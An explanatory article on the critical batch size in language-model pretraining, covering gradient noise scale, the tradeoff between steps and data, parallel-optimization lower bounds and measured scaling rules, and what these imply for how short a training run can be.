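# Critical batch size and the limits to shortening AI training runs

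## What a training run does and what sets its length

In machine learning, the critical batch size is the amount of data per training step beyond which adding more requires much more computation but saves little time. It is one of several limits on how far a developer can shorten the training of a large AI model by buying more chips. Training a leading language model takes months. A large enough cluster could do the arithmetic in hours if its chips could share the work perfectly, but they cannot, because a run is a long sequence of steps, each of which starts from the result of the one before. Extra chips help only if they reduce the number of steps or make each step shorter.

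### Tokens, loss and the training step

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It works on tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how bad those predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one quarter for the right token gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of one half gives 0.69. Pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage in making a model, starts with random parameters and adjusts them to lower the loss on a huge body of text.

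The gradient shows which way to move the parameters. It has one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. Nudging every parameter against its entry lowers the loss. An exact gradient would require a pass through all the data for every nudge, so training relies on an estimate from a random sample, the batch. One training step is one such update:

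new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

The learning rate sets how far the parameters move. Most language models train with a more elaborate rule, such as the optimizer Adam, which keeps a running record of earlier gradients. These optimizers still use the training data only through batch gradients, as Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*. Their paper measures batch size in examples, but for language models it is usually measured in tokens.

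A batch is a sample, so its gradient is a noisy estimate. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) gives the variance of this estimate as inversely proportional to the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves the typical error. A larger batch can save time only because its less noisy gradient allows a longer move in each step, which reduces the number of steps needed.

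The amount of arithmetic in a run follows a simple rule. For each token, the model's forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes about two operations per parameter: a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which produces the gradient, takes about four. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), a study of an alternative to the standard transformer design, calls this the common approximation and traces it to Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022). The approximation leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text. For models that use only some of their sub-networks on each token, N should include only the parameters in use.

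By the rule, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and the run achieves 40% of that (its utilization), 10,000 chips need 6 million seconds, or 69 days. The same calculation gives 100 minutes for 10 million chips. That is absurdly short because the calculation ignores batch size and the order in which the work has to happen.

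### Many chips, one step at a time

The most direct way to use many chips is data parallelism. *CROSSBOW* (2019), a paper on training with several graphics processors (GPUs), sets out the standard procedure. The system divides each batch equally among the processors, each of which has its own copy of the model. Each processor computes a gradient from its part of the batch. The processors then combine these gradients into one, and all copies apply the same update. A model with 200 billion parameters is too large for one chip, so a group of chips holds each copy. If each copy takes 50 chips, 10,000 chips hold 200 copies, and with a batch of 20 million tokens each copy processes 100,000 tokens.

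All this parallel work happens within a single step. Each step computes its gradient from the parameters that the previous step produced, so step 501 cannot start until step 500 is complete. A developer therefore cannot use idle chips to run later steps early, even with a million of them.

Engineers have tried to loosen this rule with asynchronous training, in which a processor adds its gradient to the shared total and moves on without waiting for slower ones. The processors then work from different versions of the model. According to *CROSSBOW*, synchronous training, in which every processor waits for the others, became the standard for deep networks because it converges better.

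### The duration of a run

Shallue and colleagues split training time into two factors, the number of steps and the average time per step. The number of steps is the number of tokens processed divided by the batch size. Real runs also lose time when hardware fails and the system has to restart and repeat work, so a third factor belongs in the formula, the share of time in which the run makes progress:

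duration = (tokens ÷ batch size) × time per step ÷ share of time in which the run makes progress

If the batch in the example above is 20 million tokens, training on 20 trillion tokens takes one million steps. Each step requires 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which take the 10,000 chips 6 seconds at 40% utilization. The million steps therefore take 69 days, as before. If the run makes progress 90% of the time, it lasts 77 days.

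The 100-minute run would need a million steps of 6 milliseconds each, a thousand steps with 20 billion tokens in every batch, or something in between. Whether a run can be that short depends on how large a batch can usefully be and how quickly thousands of chips can finish one step together.

*Distributed Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) argued that there are only two ways to speed up this kind of training: compute each update faster, or make each update larger. It gave a pessimistic account of both, because a step then often took less than a second, which left little work to divide, and updates that are too large make the loss rise sharply. Models are now far larger, so each step has much more work to divide, but the two options remain the same.

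A developer who doubles the number of chips can run twice as many copies of the model and give each copy as many tokens per step as before. The batch doubles, so the number of steps halves if the total number of tokens stays the same. The time per step hardly changes as long as communication between chips takes little time, and Shallue and colleagues noted in 2018 that this already held over a range of batch sizes on Google's large clusters of AI chips. *Tula* (2026), a paper on the time and cost of large-batch training, similarly states that with a fixed batch per worker, a bigger cluster takes fewer steps to get through the data but needs more communication.

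Alternatively, the developer can keep the batch size fixed and divide each step among more chips. Each copy of the model can process fewer tokens, or more chips can share the arithmetic of one copy. The number of steps stays at one million, and each step takes less time. Doubling the chips never quite halves that time, because each chip has less to compute but at least as much data to exchange. Whether the developer enlarges the batch or divides the step, a larger cluster has more parts that can break, which tends to lower the share of productive time.

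The table applies the formula to some invented but plausible outcomes of doubling the cluster.

| Case | Chips | Steps | Seconds per step | Productive share | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 6 | 90% | 77 |
| Batch doubled, same total tokens | 20,000 | 500,000 | 6 | 90% | 39 |
| Batch doubled, 25% more tokens needed | 20,000 | 625,000 | 6 | 90% | 48 |
| Batch doubled, same tokens, more failures | 20,000 | 500,000 | 6 | 80% | 43 |
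| Same batch, step divided perfectly | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 3 | 90% | 39 |
| Same batch, one extra second of communication | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 4 | 90% | 51 |

Here, a "faster" run is one that reaches the same loss sooner. On the same data, a run with larger batches makes fewer updates and may end with a worse model, in which case it has to process more data to match the original loss. The table row with 25% more tokens shows such a run, which finishes 29 days earlier but uses 25% more chip time. Because a run can process more data and still finish earlier, Shallue and colleagues rejected the number of passes through the data as a measure of time. They instead measured the number of steps needed to reach a goal error on data outside the training set.

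*Tula* reports how long image-recognition networks take to go through a dataset once on 8 and 16 GPUs. On a fixed number of GPUs, that time falls as the batch grows, then levels off once each GPU is fully busy. These measurements show how fast the hardware processes data, but a faster pass through the data shortens the time to reach a given loss only if the model learns as much per token with the larger batch.

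McCandlish and colleagues describe the tradeoff between training time and total computation as a curve, where every point is a run that reaches the same level of performance. At one end of the curve, a developer can save a lot of time with almost no extra computation, while at the other end even a vast amount of extra computation saves almost no time.

### The retraining loop

The length of a training run has become more important as AI systems have begun to do AI research. But some improvements to an AI system don't require a new pretraining run. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an AI agent as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, calls outside tools and keeps track of the task. Developers can change the harness, train the existing model further, or pretrain a new one, and these options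 take very different amounts of time.

A change to a model's prompts or tools (its harness) takes hours or days, mostly for testing, because the model stays the same. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent read the code, scores and logs of all earlier attempts, write new harnesses and have them tested. A typical search covered about 60 versions in 20 rounds. On a set of text-classification tasks, the best result beat a leading hand-designed system by 7.7 percentage points. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own code. Over 80 iterations, its score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from 20% to 50%. Both systems made these large gains without any change to their underlying models. Zhang and colleagues said that such an agent could in principle also rewrite the training of its model,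 but they left that out because of the computation and complexity involved.

Further training of an existing model takes days or weeks. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) gives times for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Runs on models with 4 to 30 billion parameters took between 14 and 50 hours on 16 or 32 GPUs. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), similar runs took up to five days on a single machine with eight older GPUs. Both papers used small models and modest hardware, so these times are more representative of academic experiments than of training at the leading labs, where models are far larger and the training covers many more tasks. Researchers can also combine further training with faster changes to the harness. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that improves its harness until the gains run out,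 then updates the model's parameters.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on AI that improves AI, estimated that a new pretraining run for a leading model takes about three months. The research group Epoch AI found that training times for such models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Some discoveries, such as a better network design or a better mixture of pretraining data, can reach users only through a new pretraining run, because they do little for a model that has already been pretrained without them.

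The retraining loop is the cycle in which AI systems help find better training methods, a developer pretrains a new model with those methods, and that model continues the research. People can still take part in the loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* treats agents that build and train models on their own as a future possibility. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes a similar judgement from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the 2018 paper on large batches, that AI cannot yet build a chain of successors without human intervention but may be able to soon. Human and AI researchers keep finding improvements during the months a model trains, but an idea that requires a fresh start has to wait for the next run.

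If AI systems come to produce research ideas much faster than people do, pretraining could become the slowest step in developing each new generation of models. The shortest possible training run would then limit how often a new generation could take over the research, however many chips a developer owned.

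## Why larger batches stop saving time

A larger batch helps only by making the gradient estimate less noisy. Once the noise is small compared with the gradient, increasing the batch size further mostly adds redundant computation. McCandlish and colleagues used this observation to derive a formula for the progress made in a single step, and from that the tradeoff between training time and total computation. Most later work on the critical batch size either uses their derivation or disputes it.

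### The best step with a noisy gradient

Let G be the true gradient, the average gradient over all the data a model could train on. A batch of B examples gives an estimate of G that is correct on average. The estimate's covariance, a matrix describing the size and direction of its errors, is Σ/B, where Σ is the covariance of single-example gradients. Neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent examples, but McCandlish and colleagues found that for language models the total number of tokens in a batch mattered much more than the number of separate texts.

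Suppose a step moves the parameters by a distance η (the learning rate) against some direction V. To second order, the loss then changes as follows:

loss after the step ≈ loss before − η GᵀV + ½ η² VᵀHV

The middle term is the gain from moving downhill. The last term is a penalty for curvature. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast the slope changes as the parameters move. In training, V is the gradient of a random batch, so the outcome of a step is random too. Its average is

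expected loss ≈ loss before − η |G|² + ½ η² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

Here |G|² is the squared length of the gradient, and tr(HΣ) is the sum of the noise in all directions, weighted by curvature. Noise doesn't change the average gain, because errors in opposite directions cancel. But it increases the penalty, because in a curved valley an error to either side raises the loss.

The expected loss is lowest at

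best η = ηmax ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ B)

where ηmax = |G|² ÷ GᵀHG is the best learning rate for a noiseless gradient, and

noise scale = tr(HΣ) ÷ GᵀHG

Putting the best η back into the expected loss gives the central result:

progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ B)

A noiseless gradient would make the maximum progress per step, ½ |G|⁴ ÷ GᵀHG. A step with a batch one tenth the size of the noise scale makes 9% of this progress, and doubling the batch raises that to 17%, so the number of steps almost halves. A batch equal to the noise scale achieves 50%. A batch ten times the noise scale achieves 91%, and doubling it adds only four percentage points.

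The best learning rate follows the same curve. It rises almost in proportion to batch size while batches are small, then levels off near ηmax. At twice the best rate, the expected progress is zero, and at higher rates the loss rises.

### Measuring the noise during a run

The full noise scale is expensive to compute because the Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. McCandlish and colleagues therefore made an assumption that they called unrealistic: that the curvature is the same in every direction. H then cancels, which leaves

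simplified noise scale = tr(Σ) ÷ |G|²

This is the total variance of the gradient across examples, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. A data-parallel run can measure it almost free of charge, because noise makes a batch gradient longer by a predictable amount:

expected squared length of a batch gradient = |G|² + tr(Σ) ÷ B

Measurements at two batch sizes are enough to find the two unknowns, |G|² and tr(Σ). A data-parallel run already computes gradients at two sizes, since each copy has a gradient for its share of the batch and these are combined into one for the whole batch. In the earlier example of 200 copies with 100,000 tokens each, if the squared length of the gradient averages 51 for a single copy and 1.25 for the full batch of 20 million tokens, then |G|² = 1 and tr(Σ) = 5 million, so the simplified noise scale is 5 million tokens. Single measurements fluctuate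 a lot, so people usually keep a running average of each estimate and divide the average for tr(Σ) by the average for |G|².

The measurement also depends on the learning rate. When McCandlish and colleagues briefly cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16, the simplified noise scale rose by the same factor until they restored the old settings. At a lower learning rate, the parameters settle closer to the bottom of the valley, where the average gradient is small but the noise is still large. In *OpenGNS*, a public dataset of such measurements, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the learning rate of a small language model changed the result by almost a factor of ten. But their well-tuned runs followed nearly the same path even when the batch sizes differed by a factor of 16, so one well-tuned run at a modest batch size is enough for a measurement.

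### The tradeoff between steps and data

The formula for a single step extends to a whole run. To match the progress of one noiseless step, a run with batch size B needs 1 + noise scale ÷ B steps, and therefore B + noise scale tokens. Let Smin be the number of noiseless steps that would reach the target loss, and let Emin be the sum of the noise scale over those steps. The run then needs S steps and E tokens:

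S = Smin + Emin ÷ B

E = Emin + B × Smin

With an enormous batch, S approaches Smin, the minimum number of steps. With a tiny batch, E approaches Emin, the minimum amount of data. The noise scale may change during the run, and this does not affect the result as long as the batch size stays fixed. Eliminating B gives the tradeoff curve:

(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1

McCandlish and colleagues defined the critical batch size as Emin ÷ Smin, the minimum data divided by the minimum number of steps. In their theory, this equals the average noise scale over the run. A run at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and uses twice the minimum data.

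The table shows an invented run that needs at least 100,000 steps and at least 1 trillion tokens, so its critical batch size is 10 million tokens. The number of chips grows with the batch, which keeps each step at 6 seconds.

| Batch (million tokens) | Steps | Tokens (trillions) | Chips, relative to the first row | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 500,000 | 1.25 | 1 | 35 |
| 10 | 200,000 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
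| 40 | 125,000 | 5 | 16 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 | 40 | 7.6 |

Increasing the batch size from 2.5 million to 10 million tokens removes 300,000 steps and uses an extra 2.5 million tokens per step removed. Increasing it from 40 million to 100 million removes only 15,000 steps and uses an extra 400 million tokens per step removed. The run takes at least 100,000 steps, or 6.9 days, at any batch size.

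The curve bends gradually, so the critical batch size depends on how much extra data one chooses to allow. Allowing the data to double is generous. With a limit of 20% extra data, the critical batch size in this example would be 2 million tokens instead of 10 million. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the largest batch that reaches about the same loss on the same amount of data. Published values can differ severalfold because of these differences in definition alone.

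The number of examples needed also grows linearly with batch size in a model simple enough to solve exactly. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (2026) gives the rate of learning per example as 1 ÷ (N + B + 1) for a neuron with N inputs and batch size B, so the number of examples needed is proportional to N + B + 1. A larger batch allows a larger learning rate, up to a limit set by the curvature, but it never reduces the number of examples.

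### Why a perfect gradient still needs many steps

The tradeoff curve has a minimum number of steps because a gradient gives only the slope at the current point, and a step that suits one direction may be far too long or too short for another.

The two-parameter loss ½(100x² + y²) curves 100 times as strongly along x as along y. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − η. If η is above 0.02, x overshoots the minimum by more each time and the loss grows. At the best fixed learning rate, about 0.0198, both parameters shrink by only 2% per step, and it takes 116 steps to cut the loss to a hundredth of its starting value. The gradient in this example has no noise, so using more chips to process a larger batch would not reduce the number of steps.

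The ratio between the largest and smallest curvature is called the condition number, and the minimum number of steps for plain gradient descent grows roughly in proportion to it. If the two curvatures were equal, a single step would reach the minimum, but if they differed by a factor of 1,000, the same reduction would take about 1,150 steps.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, added noise to this picture. For a direction with curvature h and noise variance c, they obtained

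expected loss after t steps = (1 − ηh)²ᵗ × initial loss + [1 − (1 − ηh)²ᵗ] × ηc ÷ [2B(2 − ηh)]

The batch size B appears only in the second term, the loss that noise keeps adding. With a small batch, the learning rate must be low to limit that term, so the first term shrinks slowly. A larger batch allows a higher rate, until the direction with the largest curvature is about to become unstable. After that, the first term limits how fast the loss can fall, and it does not depend on B. *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (2026) reports the same pattern in a related model with 100 dimensions. The number of steps at first fell in inverse proportion to the batch size, and data efficiency began to decline only as the batch approached a stability limit.

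Zhang and colleagues chose curvatures of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which resemble estimates for a real image network. Their model reproduced many of the batch-size effects seen in practice. In the model, the minimum number of steps depends on the optimizer. A method that rescales the gradient to even out the curvatures needs fewer steps, and the reduction is greatest at large batch sizes, where noise no longer obscures the difference.

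Real networks show signs of the same problem. McCandlish and colleagues trained with an almost noiseless gradient and chose the best step length each time. The first few steps lowered the loss a lot, but then the steps became tiny and progress nearly stopped. With a fixed learning rate, the typical update was about twice the best length for its direction, and the gradient swung back and forth, probably along the directions of strongest curvature. The formula for maximum progress therefore predicts the absolute speed of training poorly, though it still predicted the relative speed at different batch sizes well.

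### What theory proves about parallel work

Many chips could evaluate the loss at millions of different points at once and combine the results, instead of averaging gradients at a single point. Since the 1990s, theorists have studied whether any such scheme can avoid a long sequence of steps. In their model, an algorithm works in rounds. In each round it can request the loss and gradient at many points, but it has to choose all of them before it receives any results.

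For some functions, extra requests per round barely help. *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studies convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no false minima, and allows them to have sharp creases. It proves that no algorithm does significantly better than ordinary gradient descent for roughly the first √d rounds, where d is the number of parameters, even if the number of requests per round grows as any fixed power of d. On the hardest functions, the error after N of these rounds is still at least 1/(4√N), so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

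The proof builds a function out of many tilted planes, each sloping in its own hidden random direction. The function's value at any point is the height of the highest plane there, and a gradient computed at that point reveals only that plane. When the number of dimensions, d, is very large, almost every guess is nearly perpendicular to all the hidden directions, so even a huge number of simultaneous guesses will almost certainly uncover just one new plane, and the next round has to start from there. An older construction by Arkadi Nemirovski, who introduced the parallel version of the problem in 1994, gave the same conclusion for about d^(1/3) rounds. Bubeck and colleagues extended it by adding a steep wall to the function, which hides the planes from distant guesses.

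*Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018) contains a similar bound for functions that curve upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. In *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization*, Diakonikolas and Guzmán (2018) showed that a parallel algorithm needs nearly as many rounds as a sequential one in most of the high-dimensional settings they studied. *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* (2026) extends such bounds to a class of functions that need not be convex. For any fixed number of requests per round and in high enough dimension, finding a point where the function is half as steep can take 16 times as many rounds, the same growth as for a standard sequential method.

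These theorems rule out a general method that replaces long sequences with parallel work. They are little guide to a particular training run, because they concern the worst function in a class and a language model's loss may be much easier to minimize. They also apply only to a limited number of rounds. For a model with d = 200 billion parameters, √d is about 450,000, but the exact condition in Bubeck and colleagues' theorem holds for fewer than a thousand rounds. Beyond about √d rounds, Bubeck and colleagues showed that parallel requests do help, and they gave a method that needs fewer rounds than gradient descent.

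For smooth convex problems, Shallue and colleagues quote an upper bound on the error that again has two parts. After T steps with batch size B, one part falls as 1/√(T × B) and the other as 1/T², which doesn't depend on batch size. The theory they reviewed in 2018 was compatible with either a large benefit from bigger batches or none, so they ran experiments.

### The experiments of 2018

McCandlish and colleagues tested their predictions on image classifiers, image generators, a language model and agents that played video games. For each task they trained at many batch sizes, tuning the learning rate for each. They then fitted the tradeoff curve to the runs that reached a given performance fastest, which gave them the critical batch size. Separately, they measured the simplified noise scale during a single well-tuned run. The table gives some of their results, averaged over training.

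| Task | Unit | Critical batch size | Simplified noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | images | 200 | 900 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | images | 500 | 4,000 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | images | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Reproducing house numbers (autoencoder) | images | 40 | 2 |
| News text (Billion Word) | tokens | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Atari games | frames | 400–8,000 | 1,000–20,000 |
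| Dota 2, one against one | frames | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |

The curve fitted most tasks very well. The noise scale predicted the critical batch size only roughly, with errors of up to a factor of 8 for the classifiers and 20 for the autoencoder, but these errors were small relative to the range of critical batch sizes, which ran from tens to millions. For the full five-a-side version of Dota 2, the experiments needed to fit a curve were too expensive, so the batch of more than 8 million frames that OpenAI's team used served only as a lower bound on the critical batch size.

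The critical batch size and the noise scale both grew during training, often by a factor of ten or more. For the language model, the critical batch size started at about 700 tokens. As the loss falls, the average gradient shrinks while the noise stays about the same, so the ratio of noise to gradient rises. A batch size that is wasteful early in a run can therefore be efficient later, so some training methods enlarge the batch during the run. Model size had little direct effect. Language models of three sizes had about the same noise scale at the same loss, and the larger ones reached higher noise scales only because they reached lower losses.

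Shallue and colleagues made fewer assumptions and ran many more experiments. They trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads, each a combination of a dataset, a model and a training algorithm. They searched for the best settings again at every batch size, usually with 100 trials, instead of using a rule to adjust the learning rate.

Every workload showed the same three regions. At first, each doubling of the batch halved the number of steps. Then the savings shrank, and finally a larger batch saved no steps. The 2018 tradeoff curve has no sharp boundaries, but it looks similar in practice. At ten times the critical batch size, increasing the batch further can cut the number of steps by at most 9%. *Understanding the Effects of Data Parallelism and Sparsity on Neural Network Training* (2020) later reported the same three regions for networks with most of their connections removed.

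The positions of these regions varied widely between workloads. Perfect scaling ended at a batch of 16 examples for some and 8,192 for others, and the largest useful batch ranged from about 512 to 65,536. The optimizer had a large effect. For a small image network, perfect scaling ended at 16 images with plain gradient descent but at 256 with momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. The model mattered too. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, could use larger batches than an older type of language network on the same text, and narrow transformers could use larger batches than wide ones. The dataset had a smaller effect, and more data did not consistently allow larger batches. A critical batch size measured on one workload is therefore weak evidence about the critical batch size of another.

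The experiments also helped settle a dispute over whether large batches produce worse models. Some earlier papers had reported that they do, even when training goes well. Shallue and colleagues found no evidence that this is unavoidable, and traced much of the disagreement to studies that tuned their settings at one batch size and then used a fixed rule to choose settings for the others. Large batches sometimes needed extra protection against overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely. On ImageNet, batches above 16,384 images reached the target error within the training budget only with this protection.

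### Where the derivation fails

The derivation considers one step at a time, approximates the loss by a quadratic and assumes plain gradient descent at the best learning rate. The simplified noise scale also assumes equal curvature in all directions. Language-model training violates all of these assumptions to some degree. With Adam, for example, the best learning rate grows more slowly than the batch size, often closer to its square root. McCandlish and colleagues knew this, but their curve still fitted runs with Adam well, including those of their language model.

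The simplified noise scale has held up less well than the curve. Aach and colleagues compared it with direct measurements in 433 runs and found it too low for language models and image generators and too high for image classifiers, much as in the 2018 results. They suggest unequal curvature as a cause. In language models, unequal curvature is known to arise because some tokens are far more common than others.

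Merrill and colleagues found a much larger gap. They took partly trained language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, continued training at several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the others. The noise scale underestimated this batch size by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend. Part of this gap probably comes from the definition, because a batch can pass their test while using data less efficiently than a smaller one. Even so, the noise scale alone is not a safe way to choose a language model's batch size. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on software for training language models, therefore describes it as a useful intuition, not an exact estimator.

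Two papers from 2026 dispute the curve, mainly at small batch sizes. The curve implies that a smaller batch always needs less data. In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters at a constant learning rate, as many developers now do for most of a run. Smaller batches needed less data while the loss was high, as expected, but larger batches became more efficient as it fell further.

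Their explanation starts from the same expected loss as the 2018 derivation but keeps η fixed. If the curvature is 1 in every direction and η is small, a step makes progress only if

B > ½ × η × noise scale

Below this threshold, noise undoes all the gains, and the run never reaches the target no matter how many steps it takes. Just above it, progress is so slow that the run wastes data. For a constant noise scale, the formula from Zhou and colleagues puts the most data-efficient batch size at twice the threshold. Both batch sizes increase as the noise scale rises during training. But Zhou and colleagues used one learning rate for all batch sizes, while the 2018 theory assumes the best rate for each, so their result could mean only that the rate was too high for the small batches.

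That explanation does not work for Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, who analysed hundreds of runs with a variant of Adam and used the best learning rate tested for each batch size. In these runs too, the most data-efficient batch was far larger than a single example and grew with the amount of data. Schaipp proposed a different formula for the loss, with M for the batch size in tokens and K for the number of steps:

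loss = constant + model-size term + b ÷ M^β + c ÷ K^γ

The other letters are constants fitted to the runs. A very large batch makes the third term negligible, but the fourth shrinks only with more steps, so reaching a given loss still takes a minimum number of steps. Zhou and colleagues' formula also has this minimum. The two papers therefore change the estimate of how much data a small batch saves, but both keep a minimum number of steps, which limits how short a run can be. Zhou and colleagues' largest batch was 7.5 million tokens, so their minimum is an extrapolation for much larger batches.

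## How large the critical batch is for language models

In the 2018 experiments, critical batch sizes ranged from tens of examples to millions, so a developer cannot assume a value for a new language model. Researchers have since measured the critical batch size of modern language models and fitted formulas that predict it from the amount of training data. Their figures for the same run can differ by a factor of ten or more, mostly because they use similar names for three different quantities.

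### Three different batch sizes

On the tradeoff curve of McCandlish and colleagues, a run at the critical batch size uses twice the minimum data. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter threshold, the largest batch at which a run needs at most 20% more steps, and so at most 20% more data, than perfect scaling would predict. The extra data on the tradeoff curve grows in proportion to the batch size, so *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) puts this threshold at one fifth of McCandlish and colleagues' critical batch size. Both quantities are called the critical batch size, but "20% batch size" is a clearer name for the smaller one.

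The difference matters to a developer who wants to finish training quickly, because a run at the 20% batch size still takes six times the minimum number of steps. Increasing the batch to the full critical batch size cuts that to twice the minimum but uses 67% more data.

The two quantities can also be read from a single set of runs. For their largest model, with 1.2 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues fitted

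steps = 3,897 + 43.4 million ÷ B

with B in sequences of 512 tokens. The minimum number of steps is 3,897, and the critical batch size is 43.4 million ÷ 3,897, or about 11,100 sequences (5.7 million tokens). Their 20% batch size is about 2,540 sequences (1.3 million tokens). This is slightly more than a fifth because they counted the extra data from a run with 256 sequences per batch, which already needs a little more than the minimum.

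The lowest-loss batch size is the one that produces the best model from a fixed amount of data, regardless of the number of steps. Real runs get worse when the batch is very small, although the tradeoff curve implies that a single example would be best. Bergsma and colleagues trained a model with 610 million parameters on 12 billion tokens at eight batch sizes. The final loss was 2.579 with 0.13 million tokens per batch, 2.563 with 0.5 million (the lowest), 2.592 with 2 million and 2.891 with 17 million. For the same amount of data, their formula gives a critical batch size of 4.4 million tokens and therefore a 20% batch size of 0.9 million.

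### The effect of data size and model size

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on the C4 collection of web text, with batches of up to 8.4 million tokens. They needed to measure how many steps each batch size took to reach the same loss. This is awkward because most language-model runs lower the learning rate towards the end, so the developer has to decide in advance when the run will finish. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the parameters, which removes noise much as a falling learning rate does. In their comparisons, this worked about as well as the usual schedules.

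When model and data grew together, at about 20 tokens per parameter, the 20% batch size rose from 0.4 million tokens to 1.3 million. Either the larger models or the additional data could have caused this, so Zhang and colleagues then varied one at a time. With the data fixed at 3.1 billion tokens, the 20% batch size grew only as the model size to the power 0.087, or 6% for each doubling. With the model fixed at 302 million parameters and the data ranging from about a quarter to four times the usual amount, they found

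20% batch size ∝ D^0.47

where D is the number of training tokens. Each doubling of the data therefore allows a batch 39% larger. Ten times the data allows about three times the batch, so the number of steps still more than triples.

They offer an explanation for each result. As a suitably scaled network gets wider, its training curve approaches a limit at every batch size, so beyond some width a larger model gains no more from large batches than a smaller one does. For the effect of data, they analysed linear regression, where the final error depends on the learning rate and batch size only through their ratio. A high ratio of learning rate to batch size gives fast progress but leaves more noise in the result. A longer run has more time to make progress, so when noise is the main source of error, the best ratio falls as the data grows. Either a smaller learning rate or a larger batch lowers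 the ratio, but the larger batch takes fewer steps.

Bergsma and colleagues used a very different set-up and found that the critical batch size grew as D^0.462, nearly the same exponent. They trained about 400 models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, on cleaner data and with a learning rate that fell to zero. They also used weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, and retuned it for most batch sizes. For each batch size, they trained on several amounts of data, fitted a curve to the final losses and used it to estimate how much data was needed to reach a chosen loss. The agreement between the two groups is the best evidence that the growth comes mainly from data.

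The rule based on the amount of training data also contradicts a 2020 rule from Kaplan and colleagues, which predicted the critical batch size from the loss alone. Their rule was in line with the 2018 finding that language models of different sizes had about the same noise scale at the same loss. A larger model reaches a given loss with less data, so the two rules cannot both be exact. Bergsma and colleagues found that their results for models of different sizes fell close to a single line when plotted against the data, but on separate lines when plotted against the loss.

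Bergsma and colleagues also checked their formula against BERT, an older language model trained on 85 billion tokens. The formula predicts a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens for BERT. The developers of LAMB, an optimizer for large batches, had made BERT's training much faster by using batches of millions of tokens, but they saw no speedup when they doubled the batch from 8.4 million to 16.8 million tokens. This result matches the prediction only roughly, because the tradeoff curve predicts that the doubling should still have cut the number of steps by almost 30%.

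### Measuring the limit during a run

The critical batch size changes greatly during a training run, so a single figure for the whole run is incomplete. Merrill and colleagues tracked this change in OLMo, a family of language models with public data and saved copies from many points in training. From each saved copy, they trained branches with different batch sizes and tested whether the loss with a larger batch was within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches after 2 billion tokens. They raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Changing the batch size disturbs the loss at first, and they assumed that a batch size that had caught up after 2 billion tokens would keep up from then on.

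The critical batch size followed a similar pattern in the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 17 million tokens. The researchers estimated that it reached 8.4 million tokens in the smaller model after 168 billion tokens of training and 16.8 million after 503 billion, so they tried a run in which the batch size grew during training.

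The gradient noise scale was far too low in these models, and Merrill and colleagues see no easy way to correct it. Even if it rises and falls with the true limit, a developer needs a number of tokens, and nobody knows what factor would convert the noise scale into that limit, or whether a fixed factor exists. This matters in practice because the developers of GPT-3, an influential OpenAI model from 2020, mentioned the noise scale in their report.

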